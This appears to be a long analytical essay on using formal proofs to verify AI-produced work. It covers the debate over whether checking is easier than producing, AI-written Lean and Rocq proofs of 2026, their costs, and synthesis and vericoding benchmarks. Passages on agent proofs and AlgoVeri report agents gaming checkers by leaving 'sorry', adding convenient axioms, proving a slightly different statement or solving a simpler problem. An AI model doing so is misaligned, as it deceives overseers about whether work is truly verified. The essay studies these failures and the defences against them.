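Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, believes that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. Reviewing a paper takes less time than writing it, and investigators often uncover fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. If he is right, people can hand difficult work, including work on AI safety, to AI systems and judge the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that no output of an advanced AI would be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for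 people to check before they act on it.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, sides with Yudkowsky on this point. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that most things in his house are worse than they could be in ways buyers do not notice because they do not know what to look for. He expects the same of alignment research delegated to AI systems. One commenter answers that buyers do not need perfect products, and that civilisation depends on people relying on work they could not have done themselves.

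Wentworth has also offered a formal counterexample, which is that anyone can write a program that stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops. Christiano replied that a customer can send back any program for which the answer is not obvious. Similarly, if someone multiplies two large secret primes, other people may find it practically impossible to confirm that the product has exactly two prime factors, but the person who made it can hand over the factors.

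In one sense checking can never be harder than producing, because a checker that has a method for settling a question can ignore the attached proof and use that method. Christiano claims that checking is usually far easier. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives clear examples, including sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which almost anyone can quickly see is working. However, seeing that a website works does not show that it is secure. The person checking has to rule out every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Christiano points out that an AI system can help by finding holes, since confirming a particular hole is usually easy. The objection is that confirming many holes does not show that there are no others.

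Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring AI systems to supply formal proofs. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement in a sound formal system, and cheap, simple machines can check the proofs. They expect capable AI to make this requirement realistic, since it could find proofs that would be too much work for any human team to write. The AI's capability would then make verification easier, as long as it can find proofs for the outputs people want.

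A formal proof removes the difficulty of ruling out every hole, because it covers all inputs at once. Skill at hiding flaws does not help a proposer if the flaws violate the specification. Requiring a proof also makes Christiano's reply about unclear programs workable, since a checker can send back anything without a valid one. His everyday examples are weaker here, because a reviewer is useful without catching every error, while a gatekeeper for dangerous outputs may have to catch them all. The theory of interactive proofs also does not carry over directly to human reviewers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, while people skip steps and get tired.

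Wentworth's objection still holds wherever it is hard to say what people want. In the discussion below his post, one example is a buyer who receives a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is best for him. He can check every step and still not know whether the proof makes the right assumptions about his values. Another example is a contractor's C program. Describing exactly what it should do can take as much work as writing it, and an expert in software security would distrust the assumptions behind the proof. This is much less of a problem at the waterworks, where one sentence about overflowing covers every controller.

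Yudkowsky's claim is harder to assess because it concerns outputs nobody has seen yet. Some of them might be programs or machine designs with clear specifications, and his argument is much weaker for these. For a plan that depends on how governments and companies will react, people would first need a world model that covers those reactions, and a proof checker cannot establish whether a model does.

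## Measuring how far AI provers have cut the cost

Asking the proposer for a proof helps only if AI systems can find long proofs at an affordable price. Until recently this was mostly a hope. Donaldson dates the change to the models of late 2025, in his case Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With AI help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. During 2026 several companies published proofs millions of lines long. These proofs give a first idea of how far f, the cost of finding a proof, has fallen, although most of the measurements come from the companies themselves.

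### How a model and a proof assistant work together

A language model on its own often writes proofs that look right but contain errors. A proof assistant finds the errors, so engineers connect the two in a loop. Suppose a model has to prove that no tank overflows after the town fits the slower valves:

1. The model proposes the invariant "no tank ever passes level 9" and a proof that every step preserves it.
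2. Lean rejects the proof and displays the case that is still open, a tank at level 9 with its valve shut and one unit flowing in.
3. The model adds a condition to the invariant, that any tank at level 9 has its valve open.
4. Lean displays a new open case, because nothing yet shows that the valve has opened by then. The model states this as a separate lemma about the controller's code and proves it.
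5. Lean accepts the whole proof.

Rejected attempts waste only computing time, because nobody acts on them and they don't weaken the final proof. Donaldson describes the model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates".

A model can prove a long theorem with much less compute if it splits the proof into lemmas and keeps each one it finishes. If a proof has ten lemmas and the model gets each one right half the time, it will get all ten right in a single attempt about once in 1,024 tries. If it can keep finished lemmas, it needs about 20 attempts, each a tenth as long. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a similar effect from a project in which AI agents translated a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from Rocq into Lean and proved that each translation means the same as the original. Most statements build on earlier ones. When a model had to handle a statement together with everything it depends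 on, each additional dependency cut the number of successes to about a third, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. The agents did far better once they could treat finished pieces as given.

Somebody also has to decide which lemmas to try. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person as its "project manager". AI agents now do much of this work too. In *QEDIA* (2026), a system for verifying quantum programs, a leader agent defines the task and coordinates subagents, which try existing lemmas and automatic tactics before editing and repairing their proofs.

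A wrong attempt wastes only computing time if the agent cannot tamper with the check. An agent could leave a "sorry" in the proof, add a convenient axiom or prove a slightly different statement. *QEDIA* therefore searches the finished proof for such gaps and has Lean list every axiom it uses. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) applies five checks to each proof, two of them aimed at proofs that pass all the mechanical checks "yet are not genuine". Agents with access to files and the internet are also harder to evaluate. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) runs them in an isolated environment and warns that leaked information and infrastructure errors can invalidate overall scores.

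### What the largest proofs of 2026 establish

The project in which Anthropic and Theorem turned fuzz tests into proofs is the largest by length, at 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover whether a program exits normally on inputs under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, but not whether its output is correct.

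Because the proofs are about the machine instructions, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. Rocq, a separate program, checked every proof, and Claude repaired faulty code and proved the repaired versions correct. РБК-Украина reports the limits that Anthropic gives: the programs run as a single thread, include all the code they need in one file and use RISC-V instructions, and the proofs rely on a model of the Linux operating system. Most computers and phones use other kinds of processor, so the proofs do not cover the programs they run.

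Google DeepMind's work on Signal, published in November, covers one library but proves much stronger properties. Its system, AlphaProof Code, used agents based on the company's Gemini 4 Carbon model to analyse libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages, as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. The properties include confidentiality, authentication and the protection of messages before and after an attacker temporarily gains access to a device. Tom's Hardware reports that 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the protocol and another 5.3 million prove that the machine instructions implement it. More than 80% of the proof connects the protocol to the compiled program.

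Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the 6.5 million lines rest on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, which contain the specification and the machine description. The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic components work, and they do not cover the rest of the app. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) says that human experts reviewed every specification and that the verification took four weeks. To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and it proved both faulty versions insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work sped up the project, and that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost.

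The third large result is a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians later began rewriting it in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents finished this work between 7 and 17 August 2026. The Lean proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent programs have checked it.

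The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents posted each lemma on a shared platform, where other agents usually checked whether it was true before anyone tried to prove it. These checks caught several false lemmas early. The agents were poor at predicting how long work would take. On the fourth day, one agent found that a lemma estimated to take a few days depended on a theorem estimated to take months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish another theorem, but the agents finished it that evening.

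The formalization relied on work done before those eleven days. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic had made several earlier attempts, which contributed about 7% of the final non-boilerplate lines. The agents also adapted 106 files from two existing projects and built on Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

### How much human work the proofs replaced

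One way to estimate the saving is to divide the length of each proof by the seL4 team's rate of 15,000 lines per person-year. The table compares the result with what people thought the work would take without AI. The first row comes from a talk published by Lean (2026) about how computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of the compiler for Move, a language for financial contracts.

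| Project | Lines of proof | Person-years at seL4's speed | Estimate without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move compiler component | 39,000 | 2.6 | 5 to 6 months | 27 working days |
| Textbook translation | 215,000 | 14 | 2.5 person-years | 15 hours of human work, plus computing |
| Signal library | 6.5 million | 430 | "years" for expert teams | 4 weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 10.5 million | 700 | several years | 11 days |

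Counting lines seems to exaggerate the saving. In the first two rows, the line count implies five to six times as much work as people estimated. Machine-written proofs may be longer than human ones, and seL4's proof was probably harder to write, per line, than most others. If the same correction applied to Fermat's Last Theorem, the 700 person-years would shrink to about 120, which is still two dozen mathematicians working for five years. But two small projects are a weak basis for such a correction.

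With Claude, Sergey finished four to five times as fast as he would have alone, by the talk's estimate. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight, and the reasoning about function calls took two days.

The textbook translation saved much more work. AI agents translated and proved 97% of the statements without help, and the remaining 39 were all held up by six very hard ones. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then completed the rest. Theorem compares these 15 hours with 2.5 person-years and calls this a 350-fold speed-up. The comparison leaves out the computing and the work of building the tool that generated the specifications. The 2.5 person-years are also an estimate, close to the result of dividing the textbook's 6,000 lines by 2,558 verified lines per person-year, which Theorem gives as the median for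 landmark projects.

Other comparisons mix different kinds of time. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page paper by OpenAI, whereas OpenAI needed 17 hours. The estimate assumes 800 hours per page, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many processors may have been running. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports moving the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks with parallel coding agents. The original took about 3 person-years, but the agents could start from the finished proof. Category Labs, in *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, describes a proof that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. Category Labs would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of that proof, but has not reported trying.

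AI provers have not made proofs shorter. The textbook translation has 215,000 lines of proof for 25,000 lines of Lean, or about nine to one, compared with 19 to one for seL4 and five to one for CompCert. The translation's proofs only had to show that two versions of a statement agree. The fuzz-test project averages about 750,000 lines for each of its 239 entry points, more than four times the length of seL4's whole refinement proof, for a much weaker property. Its proofs are longer partly because a proof about machine instructions has to deal with many more steps than one about C code. In mathematics, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives about 60,000 lines for the human-written proof of the four-colour theorem, and the Fermat proof is 175 times as long.

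### Weak benchmark results and selected targets

AI provers do less well on benchmarks than in the headline projects. AutoVerus, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, proved 90% of the tasks in a collection of 150 small Rust programs. RagVerus then applied the same approach to larger projects and supplied example proofs from each one. In three of those projects, GPT-4o proved 20% of the tasks or fewer. That is a large drop from small programs to real projects, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are much better at proofs.

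*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* follows successive Claude and OpenAI models from January 2025 to April 2026 on the same 20 programming tasks. In one part, the models had to write a program that passed a set of tests, and in the other they had to prove that a given program met its specification. The success rate for proofs stayed at least 75 percentage points below the rate for tests, so no model can have proved more than five of the 20. The sample is small, and every model received identical prompts, whereas Theorem's agents could revise their work until the checker accepted it. That may explain much of the gap between 25% at best here and 97% for Theorem's agents. If so, the software around the model matters about as much as the model.

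The large projects also had favourable targets. Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line statement, and the mathematics behind it was already published. The fuzz-test project could derive its specifications from existing tests and had to show only that the code didn't crash. Signal had a documented protocol and earlier proofs to build on. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify software is significantly harder than training it for mathematics, which has long-established rules, and that someone must first specify what an application should do. DeepMind's researchers found that most of their effort went into specifications.

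A list of finished proofs also does not give the acceptance rate p, the share of attempts that end in a proof. With 239 entry points proved, p would be about 96% if Claude had tried 250 and about 24% if it had tried 1,000.

Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic has published the Fermat proof and DeepMind is publishing its proof and specification, so anyone with enough computing power can run a checker on them. But outsiders cannot check how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used or how much help people gave, and these determine f.

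Longer proofs increase c, the cost of checking. The groups that certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis needed about a day. At that pace, 180 million lines would take about 11 days, although Rocq may be faster or slower than Lean and engineers can check independent proofs in parallel. An 11-day check is manageable once, but less so if every change requires a new one. In the ARIA programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that today's proof infrastructure was designed for people, and wants checkers that work in parallel and don't have to re-check everything when someone adds a fact.

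No person will read these proofs either. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's small checking program in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. This answers the worry about one computer checking another's work, as long as people have read the statement being proved. But a proof nobody has read is hard to reuse. Anthropic says its Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

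### Whether AI-written invariants get round state explosion

None of this contradicts Donaldson's view that AI can help write proofs but cannot reduce the number of states in a system. However, finding an invariant is like writing a proof, and a verifier that has one no longer needs to visit every state. The hardest part of its check concerns single steps, each involving only two states. For twenty tanks, with 100 bits per state, a solver gets a formula with about 200 variables plus some auxiliary ones, instead of a list of 10^26 states. The improvement also holds in theory. A single pair of states is enough to show that a proposed invariant is wrong, so looking for the flaw is in NP, whereas deciding whether the plant is safe without an invariant is PSPACE-complete.

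In the fuzz-test project, the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no tool could try them all. Claude's proofs still cover every input because they are based on the program's instructions and loops. This suggests that the number of states alone does not prevent AI systems from verifying a program.

A program may still lack a usable invariant. Suppose the taps at the waterworks run on separate computers that request and return the four permits by sending messages. The state now includes every message in transit, and the messages can arrive in many orders. The invariant "permits in use plus permits in transit never exceed four" covers all of these orders in one line. It works because the designer made every permit countable. If each tap instead estimated from recent traffic whether the main had room, there might be no such invariant, and the proof would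 have to work through the possible histories. The number of cases would then grow as rapidly for an AI prover as for a model checker.

The published results provide little evidence about such cases. The fuzz-test proofs cover only single-threaded programs, whereas state explosion is worst in systems whose parts run in parallel. Chip designs have many parallel parts, and the small neural networks that serve as certificates for them have beaten established tools. But those networks were trained for that purpose and are not language models.

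Another weakness of automatic solvers, Donaldson explains, is that a change as trivial as renaming a variable can make them fail on a program they verified the day before. Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this problem worsened as their verified authorisation software grew, and eventually delayed releases. AI agents could take over the repairs.

### Growth in AI output and falls in proof cost

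ARIA had to act on these trends before most of the results existed. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI provers because it expected ordinary models to be good enough. Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that he would probably have selected no team.

The events of 2026 mostly support Dalrymple. Anthropic used Claude and DeepMind used Gemini, and *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* notes that general coding agents now handle competition mathematics and substantial formalisation without a dedicated prover. Yet in May 2026 Ammann wrote that the ability to verify software had not kept pace with the speed at which AI writes it. Both can be right, because Dalrymple was talking about what a model can prove when asked. Ammann was talking about the share of all new software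 that anybody verifies, which can fall even as AI systems become much better provers.

To know which side is growing faster, we would need comparable figures for the length of AI outputs, their number and the cost of proving them. Only length is measured fairly regularly. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that models complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

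| Quantity | Evidence | Observed change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks | METR's measurements | Doubles every three to four months | METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable |
| Amount of AI-written code | Share of GitHub projects with active coding agents | More than doubled since late 2025 | Counts projects, not lines of code |
| Success at proofs | 20 programming tasks, January 2025 to April 2026 | At most 25% throughout | Small sample, no prices |
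| Human work per proof | Single projects | 4 to 350 times less than estimated without AI | Different tasks, estimated baselines |

Theorem took four projects in which AI systems wrote programs and proved them correct, measured how long people needed to write the hardest programs involved, and added the results to METR's chart. It concluded that verified programming seems to be catching up with unverified programming. But a curve through four points is weak evidence, particularly when the points come from different kinds of task. METR's figures describe tasks that models complete half the time, while Theorem used the hardest problem that each project had solved. The chart also counts only the time people need to write the programs, not the time to prove them correct.

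The task-length series shows how fast proof costs would have to fall. If task length doubles every four months, tasks become eight times as long each year. If programs grow at the same rate and proof effort is proportional to program length, the cost per line of code stays constant, but the cost per program rises eightfold each year unless provers become eight times as efficient. If proof effort grows with the square of specification length and specifications grow as fast as programs, provers would have to become 64 times as efficient each year to keep the cost per program constant. Sergey's saving of a factor of four to five compares AI with no AI, so it would offset less than one year of growth even in the linear case. Theorem's factor of 350 would offset almost three years of growth in the linear case and a little over one year in the quadratic case.

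Long statements also seem disproportionately hard for AI provers. In the textbook translation, a statement's number of lines was the best predictor of how much computing it needed, and most statements of 17 lines or more were hard or very hard. This fits the quadratic pattern in human proofs, so splitting programs into small modules should help AI provers too.

Cheaper computing does not reduce the cost of proving code correct relative to the cost of writing it, because it makes both cheaper. Suppose a model proves its code correct at seL4's ratio of 19 lines of proof per line of code, and writes three lines of proof for every one it keeps. If a line of proof takes as much computing as a line of code, proving takes 57 times as much computing as writing the code. That factor falls only if proofs become shorter relative to the code or fewer attempts fail. More capable models should waste fewer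 attempts, but the proofs written in 2026 show no sign of getting shorter. For a property as weak as the absence of crashes, simple automatic tools can keep the factor much lower, provided the code is regular enough for them.

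## Building the system from its specification instead of checking it afterwards

So far, the waterworks engineer has waited for a finished controller and then looked for a proof that it meets its specification. The alternative is synthesis, which means deriving the controller from the specification so that it is correct by construction. The shield that a computer derived for the hot-water tank was a simple case. The logician Alonzo Church posed the general problem, now called reactive synthesis, in 1957 for systems that react to their surroundings indefinitely.

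### A game between the controller and its environment

*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) describes reactive synthesis as a game that never ends. In each round the environment makes a move, such as delivering water, and the controller responds. The controller wins if the whole sequence of moves satisfies the specification. A strategy that wins whatever the environment does is a correct controller. If no such strategy exists, the specification is unrealizable, meaning no controller can meet it.

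A game with two states is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a tank holds at most one unit of water. In each step, the feed either delivers a unit or pauses. The controller detects which, then opens or closes the valve. An open valve lets out one unit, even one that has just arrived.

| Tank before the step | Feed | Result if the valve is open | Result if the valve is shut |
|---|---|---|---|
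| Empty | Pauses | Empty | Empty |
| Empty | Delivers | Empty | Full |
| Full | Pauses | Empty | Full |
| Full | Delivers | Full | Overflow |

The town wants the tank never to overflow, to be full again and again so that there is water to use, and to be empty again and again so that the water stays fresh. The engineer solves the game as follows:

1. Cross out the move that causes an overflow. The controller still has a reply to everything the feed can do in both states, so it can avoid an overflow forever. If some state had been left without a reply, the engineer would have had to cross out every move that allows the feed to force the tank into that state, and so on backwards.
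2. Try to fill the tank. This takes a delivery, but the feed may pause forever, and then the tank stays empty. The environment wins, so the specification is unrealizable.
3. Add the assumptions that the feed delivers again and again and also pauses again and again. When the tank is empty, the controller keeps the valve shut until a unit arrives. When the tank is full, it opens the valve. The tank then stays full while water arrives and empties at the next pause.

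The result is the rule "open the valve exactly when the tank is full", and solving the game proves the rule correct. Step 2 is also useful because, before anyone writes a controller, it shows that the town asked for something impossible.

### Why synthesis is harder than checking

A model checker examines a given controller, while a synthesis tool has to find one that meets the specification or show that none exists. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time grows like 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, which is about 10^308 for n = 10. Checking a finished system against an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, so synthesis is provably harder in the worst case.

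The two exponentials come from two successive steps. According to Jacobs and colleagues, a tool can translate a formula into an automaton in exponential time, but this automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that its correct move can depend on what happens later. A controller has to act without knowing the future, so it needs a deterministic automaton, and building one can add a second exponential.

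For example, suppose the waterworks has n on/off sensors, and an inspector presses a button once. In that step, a lamp must light if and only if the current combination of readings has occurred before. The length of the formula for this requirement grows only in proportion to n, but the controller has to remember which of the 2^n combinations have occurred, and there are 2^(2^n) possible sets of them. With ten sensors, an algorithm that lists the controller's states one by one would have to go through about 10^308 of them, while a programmer would keep a table with 1,024 yes/no entries.

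Engineers can avoid the second exponential by writing the specification in a restricted form called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Apart from rules about single steps, it may only say that if certain things happen again and again, certain others must too. The little tank's specification has this form. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that a tool can solve such games in time proportional to the cube of the number of states.

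One ordinary tank has 20 states, and the cube of that is only 8,000. But ten tanks have 10^13 states, so state explosion remains a problem. The inspector's lamp does not get easier either, because to fit it into GR(1), the engineer would have to add the controller's memory to the model as 10^308 extra states.

### What current tools can synthesise

Synthesis tools have competed in a yearly competition, SYNTCOMP, since 2014. In the main track, a tool receives an LTL specification and has an hour to build a circuit that meets it or report that none exists. The organisers run a model checker on the circuits. The best tool solved 267 of 286 cases (93%) in 2018 and 827 of 924 (90%) in 2021. In 2025 the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of 1,586 (82%). The percentage fell even though the tools improved, because the organisers add larger versions of a problem once several tools find it too easy.

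Most of these problems are small. In 2021 the median case had four inputs, three outputs and a formula of 896 characters, and no case had more than 70 inputs. A waterworks with twenty tanks would need 80 inputs just for the water levels, at four bits per tank. Most of the leading tools first translate the formula into an automaton, and the cases they failed to solve typically had ten inputs and formulas of about 3,300 characters.

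But few problems come close to the worst case. Some tools limit how often a controller may put off something it still has to do, and raise the limit only if they find no solution. Jacobs and colleagues cite an experiment in which one such tool quickly solved 667 cases, needing a limit of 2 for 546 of them and never more than 8. Still, they note that industry has adopted model checking but not synthesis.

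Machine learning has recently improved the results. *SemML*, a tool that uses it to guide a conventional algorithm, won the track for deciding whether a controller exists, which another tool had dominated for years. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the conventional algorithm with general language models. The models received the 1,586 specifications from 2025, without any names or comments that might have served as hints, and had to write circuits in Verilog, a language that hardware engineers use. A model checker then had ten minutes to check each circuit. If it found a violation, the language model received the counterexample and could try again, up to twice.

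| Solver | Solved at first attempt | After one counterexample | After two counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt (2025 winner) | 1,297 | | |

The models also handled unrealizable specifications, for which they had to write a circuit for the environment that defeats every controller. GPT-5.5 solved 752 of these cases at its first attempt. Schmitt and colleagues think it matters that the model works with compact descriptions. In Verilog, the lamp's memory is a table of 1,024 bits, and the model never has to list the 10^308 states.

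The comparison is not quite fair to the older tools. It did not equalize computing power, and the competition's problems are public, so the models may have seen many of them in training. Reasoning is also essential, as GPT-5.5 solved only 123 cases without it. Each model solved more cases with more reasoning, but every further gain required multiplying the amount of reasoning.

With a language model, synthesis becomes a series of guesses, each checked by an ordinary model checker. This avoids the doubly exponential search, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether a solution exists, and the model checker's limits apply to every circuit the language model proposes.

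Schmitt and colleagues also asked for designs that work for any number of clients, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. With feedback, Gemini solved about 38 of the 57 families of specifications, meaning that the model checker accepted its designs at every size tested, up to the largest in the competition. The designs could still fail at larger sizes, and ruling that out would take an argument that does not depend on size, like the waterworks invariant.

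### Refining a design step by step

Synthesis leaves all design decisions to the computer. In stepwise refinement, people make the decisions and prove each one correct as they go. The designer begins with a very abstract description and makes it more concrete, one step at a time. Each step needs a proof that the new version does only what the previous one allowed. For the waterworks, the versions could be:

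1. After every step, no tank has overflowed. This version does not say how the controller achieves that.
2. The controller opens the valve of every tank at level 8 or higher. The proof is the argument about tanks at level 7 and level 8.
3. A loop goes through a list of readings and sets the valves one after another. The proof shows that the loop reaches every tank and never undoes an earlier setting.
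4. The program stores each level in eight bits. The proof shows that levels stay between 0 and 9, so the numbers never become too large for the memory.

Each proof deals with a single decision, so the proof for version 3 does not involve water, and the proof for version 2 does not involve loops. The seL4 team also used refinement proofs, but applied them to a kernel whose C code it had written by hand, and then had to work out which invariants that code relied on.

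Refinement also reveals mistakes early. Suppose the designer decides in version 2 to save power by reading the levels only every third step. A tank at level 7 keeps its valve shut, so it can take in three units before the next reading and overflow. The proof fails before anyone has written a loop. If the designer lowers the threshold to 7, the proof works again, because a tank at level 6 reaches 9 at most.

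The best-known industrial use of refinement is the safety-critical software for line 14 of the Paris metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Engineers developed the software with the B method, a form of refinement that the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial invented. They wrote more than 100,000 lines in B's notation, and a tool translated the final version into about 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. According to figures Abrial published in 2006, the project needed about 27,800 proofs. Automatic provers found roughly 92% of them, and people completed the rest in about seven person-months.

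Line 14 has ten times as much code as seL4, but its proofs took seven person-months, about a nineteenth of the 11 person-years that went into seL4's two refinement proofs. This comparison overstates the B method's advantage, because the seven person-months leave out writing the models, which were longer than the program. Train-control software is also much more regular than a kernel, which manages memory and interrupts. But people had to do only a small share of the proofs themselves, which suggests that dividing a proof to match the structure of the design makes it much easier to automate.

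### AI systems that write the code and the proof together

A language model can combine these approaches by writing a program, its invariants and its proof together and revising them until a checker accepts them. Researchers call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from an informal request and nobody proves anything about it.

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 build an interpreter for RV32I, the basic 32-bit instruction set of RISC-V processors. An interpreter is a program that imitates a processor. The agent received the text of the official manual for 47 instructions, and nobody intervened after that. It worked in three stages:

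1. It wrote a plan that separated pure calculation from input and output, and listed the properties that each instruction should have.
2. It wrote the calculations as functions in Rocq, along with theorems and proofs. When Rocq rejected something, the agent received the open goal and tried again.
3. A tool translated the accepted functions into C++, and the agent added 88 lines to connect them to the outside world.

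One of the instructions, JALR, jumps to an address computed from a register and saves a return address. The agent proved that the return address is the current address plus 4, that the jump goes to the right address with the last bit set to zero, and that memory and all other registers stay unchanged. The last property is easy to forget, but without it, an instruction that jumps correctly and damages another register would pass the proof.

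The agent finished within 30 minutes. It wrote 937 lines of program and 922 lines of specifications and proofs, or about one per line of program, compared with 19 lines of proof per line of program for seL4. The proof could be this short partly because an interpreter's code and its specification are nearly identical. For example, the theorem requires the saved address to be the current one plus 4, and the code adds 4 to the current address. The run used about 21 million tokens, or more than 11,000 per line of Rocq, so almost all the text the agent processed went into planning, failed attempts and repairs.

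The finished interpreter passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on 98 million generated inputs without crashing. However, the same model generated the tests and the specifications, so both could contain the same misreading of the manual. Fang and Xiong also assume that the translation from Rocq to C++ is correct.

### Success rates on benchmarks

One interpreter is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of tasks, with 12,504 formal specifications for which a model has to write a program and a proof. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny has a built-in automatic solver, so the programmer supplies invariants and the solver looks for the proof. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language for fast low-level software.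 In Lean, the model has to write the proof itself. On Dafny tasks that required only the proof, success rose from 68% to 96% within a year.

These percentages do not show which language is easiest, because the tasks differ from one language to the next. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages, with matching specifications written by experts. The models had up to 15 rounds to revise their work after error messages. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of tasks that passed the verifier, and the second is the share left after another language model removed programs that cheated or used a different algorithm from the one the task named.

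| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49%, 43% | 14%, 12% | 23%, 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 56%, 40% | 26%, 25% | 9%, 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44%, 29% | 13%, 10% | 26%, 14% |

The results are much lower than those of Bursuc and colleagues, mainly because the algorithms are harder. Many of them depend on a property of a whole data structure. For example, a red-black tree stores sorted data in branches of similar length. It is fairly easy to prove that one small rearrangement keeps the data sorted, but hard to prove that inserting an item keeps the entire tree balanced. The models did worst on algorithms about networks of connected points, where a proof must track everything the program has visited so far. Similarly, in the human-written proof of seL4, invariants about the whole kernel took up most of the first refinement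 proof.

The kind of failure depended on the language. In Dafny, Gemini soon stopped making syntax errors and spent the remaining rounds on the logic, which nearly tripled its success rate. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist. After the third round, extra rounds helped the open model GPT-OSS-120B very little, and starting from scratch worked about as well.

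Some of the programs passed by using a "sorry" in place of a proof or a contradictory assumption, which a careful verifier catches. Others were correct but solved a simpler problem, which no proof checker can detect if the specification does not exclude it.

Another benchmark, VERINA, requires models to write code, specifications and proofs in Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The company Harmonic reported in 2025 that its AI system Aristotle had generated proofs for 96.8% of the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues consider VERINA's tasks algorithmically easy and note that Harmonic found errors in 10% of the benchmark's specifications. The models that Zhao's team tested on AlgoVeri are older than those used in the Signal and Fermat's Last Theorem proofs, so newer models would probably do better on it.

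The evidence on which language is easiest for agents conflicts. Dafny was clearly the easiest in AlgoVeri, but when Fang and Xiong gave their agent the interpreter task in Dafny, the agent did not finish within 30 minutes. Dafny's automatic solver kept timing out without showing what was wrong, whereas Rocq always showed the open goal. Automatic solvers may be better for small programs and proof assistants for larger ones, but a single run on one project is not enough evidence to be sure. Zhao and colleagues add that Dafny users have to trust a large solver with a history of bugs.

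### Building for proof or proving what exists

When the same designer or AI system writes the program and the proof, it can keep the structure that makes the proof short. For example, someone who designs the waterworks taps around permits knows the invariant from the start, while someone who receives a finished controller has to work out why it works. This reduces f, the effort of finding a proof. It can also raise the acceptance rate, because the proposer can drop a design as soon as its proof gets stuck.

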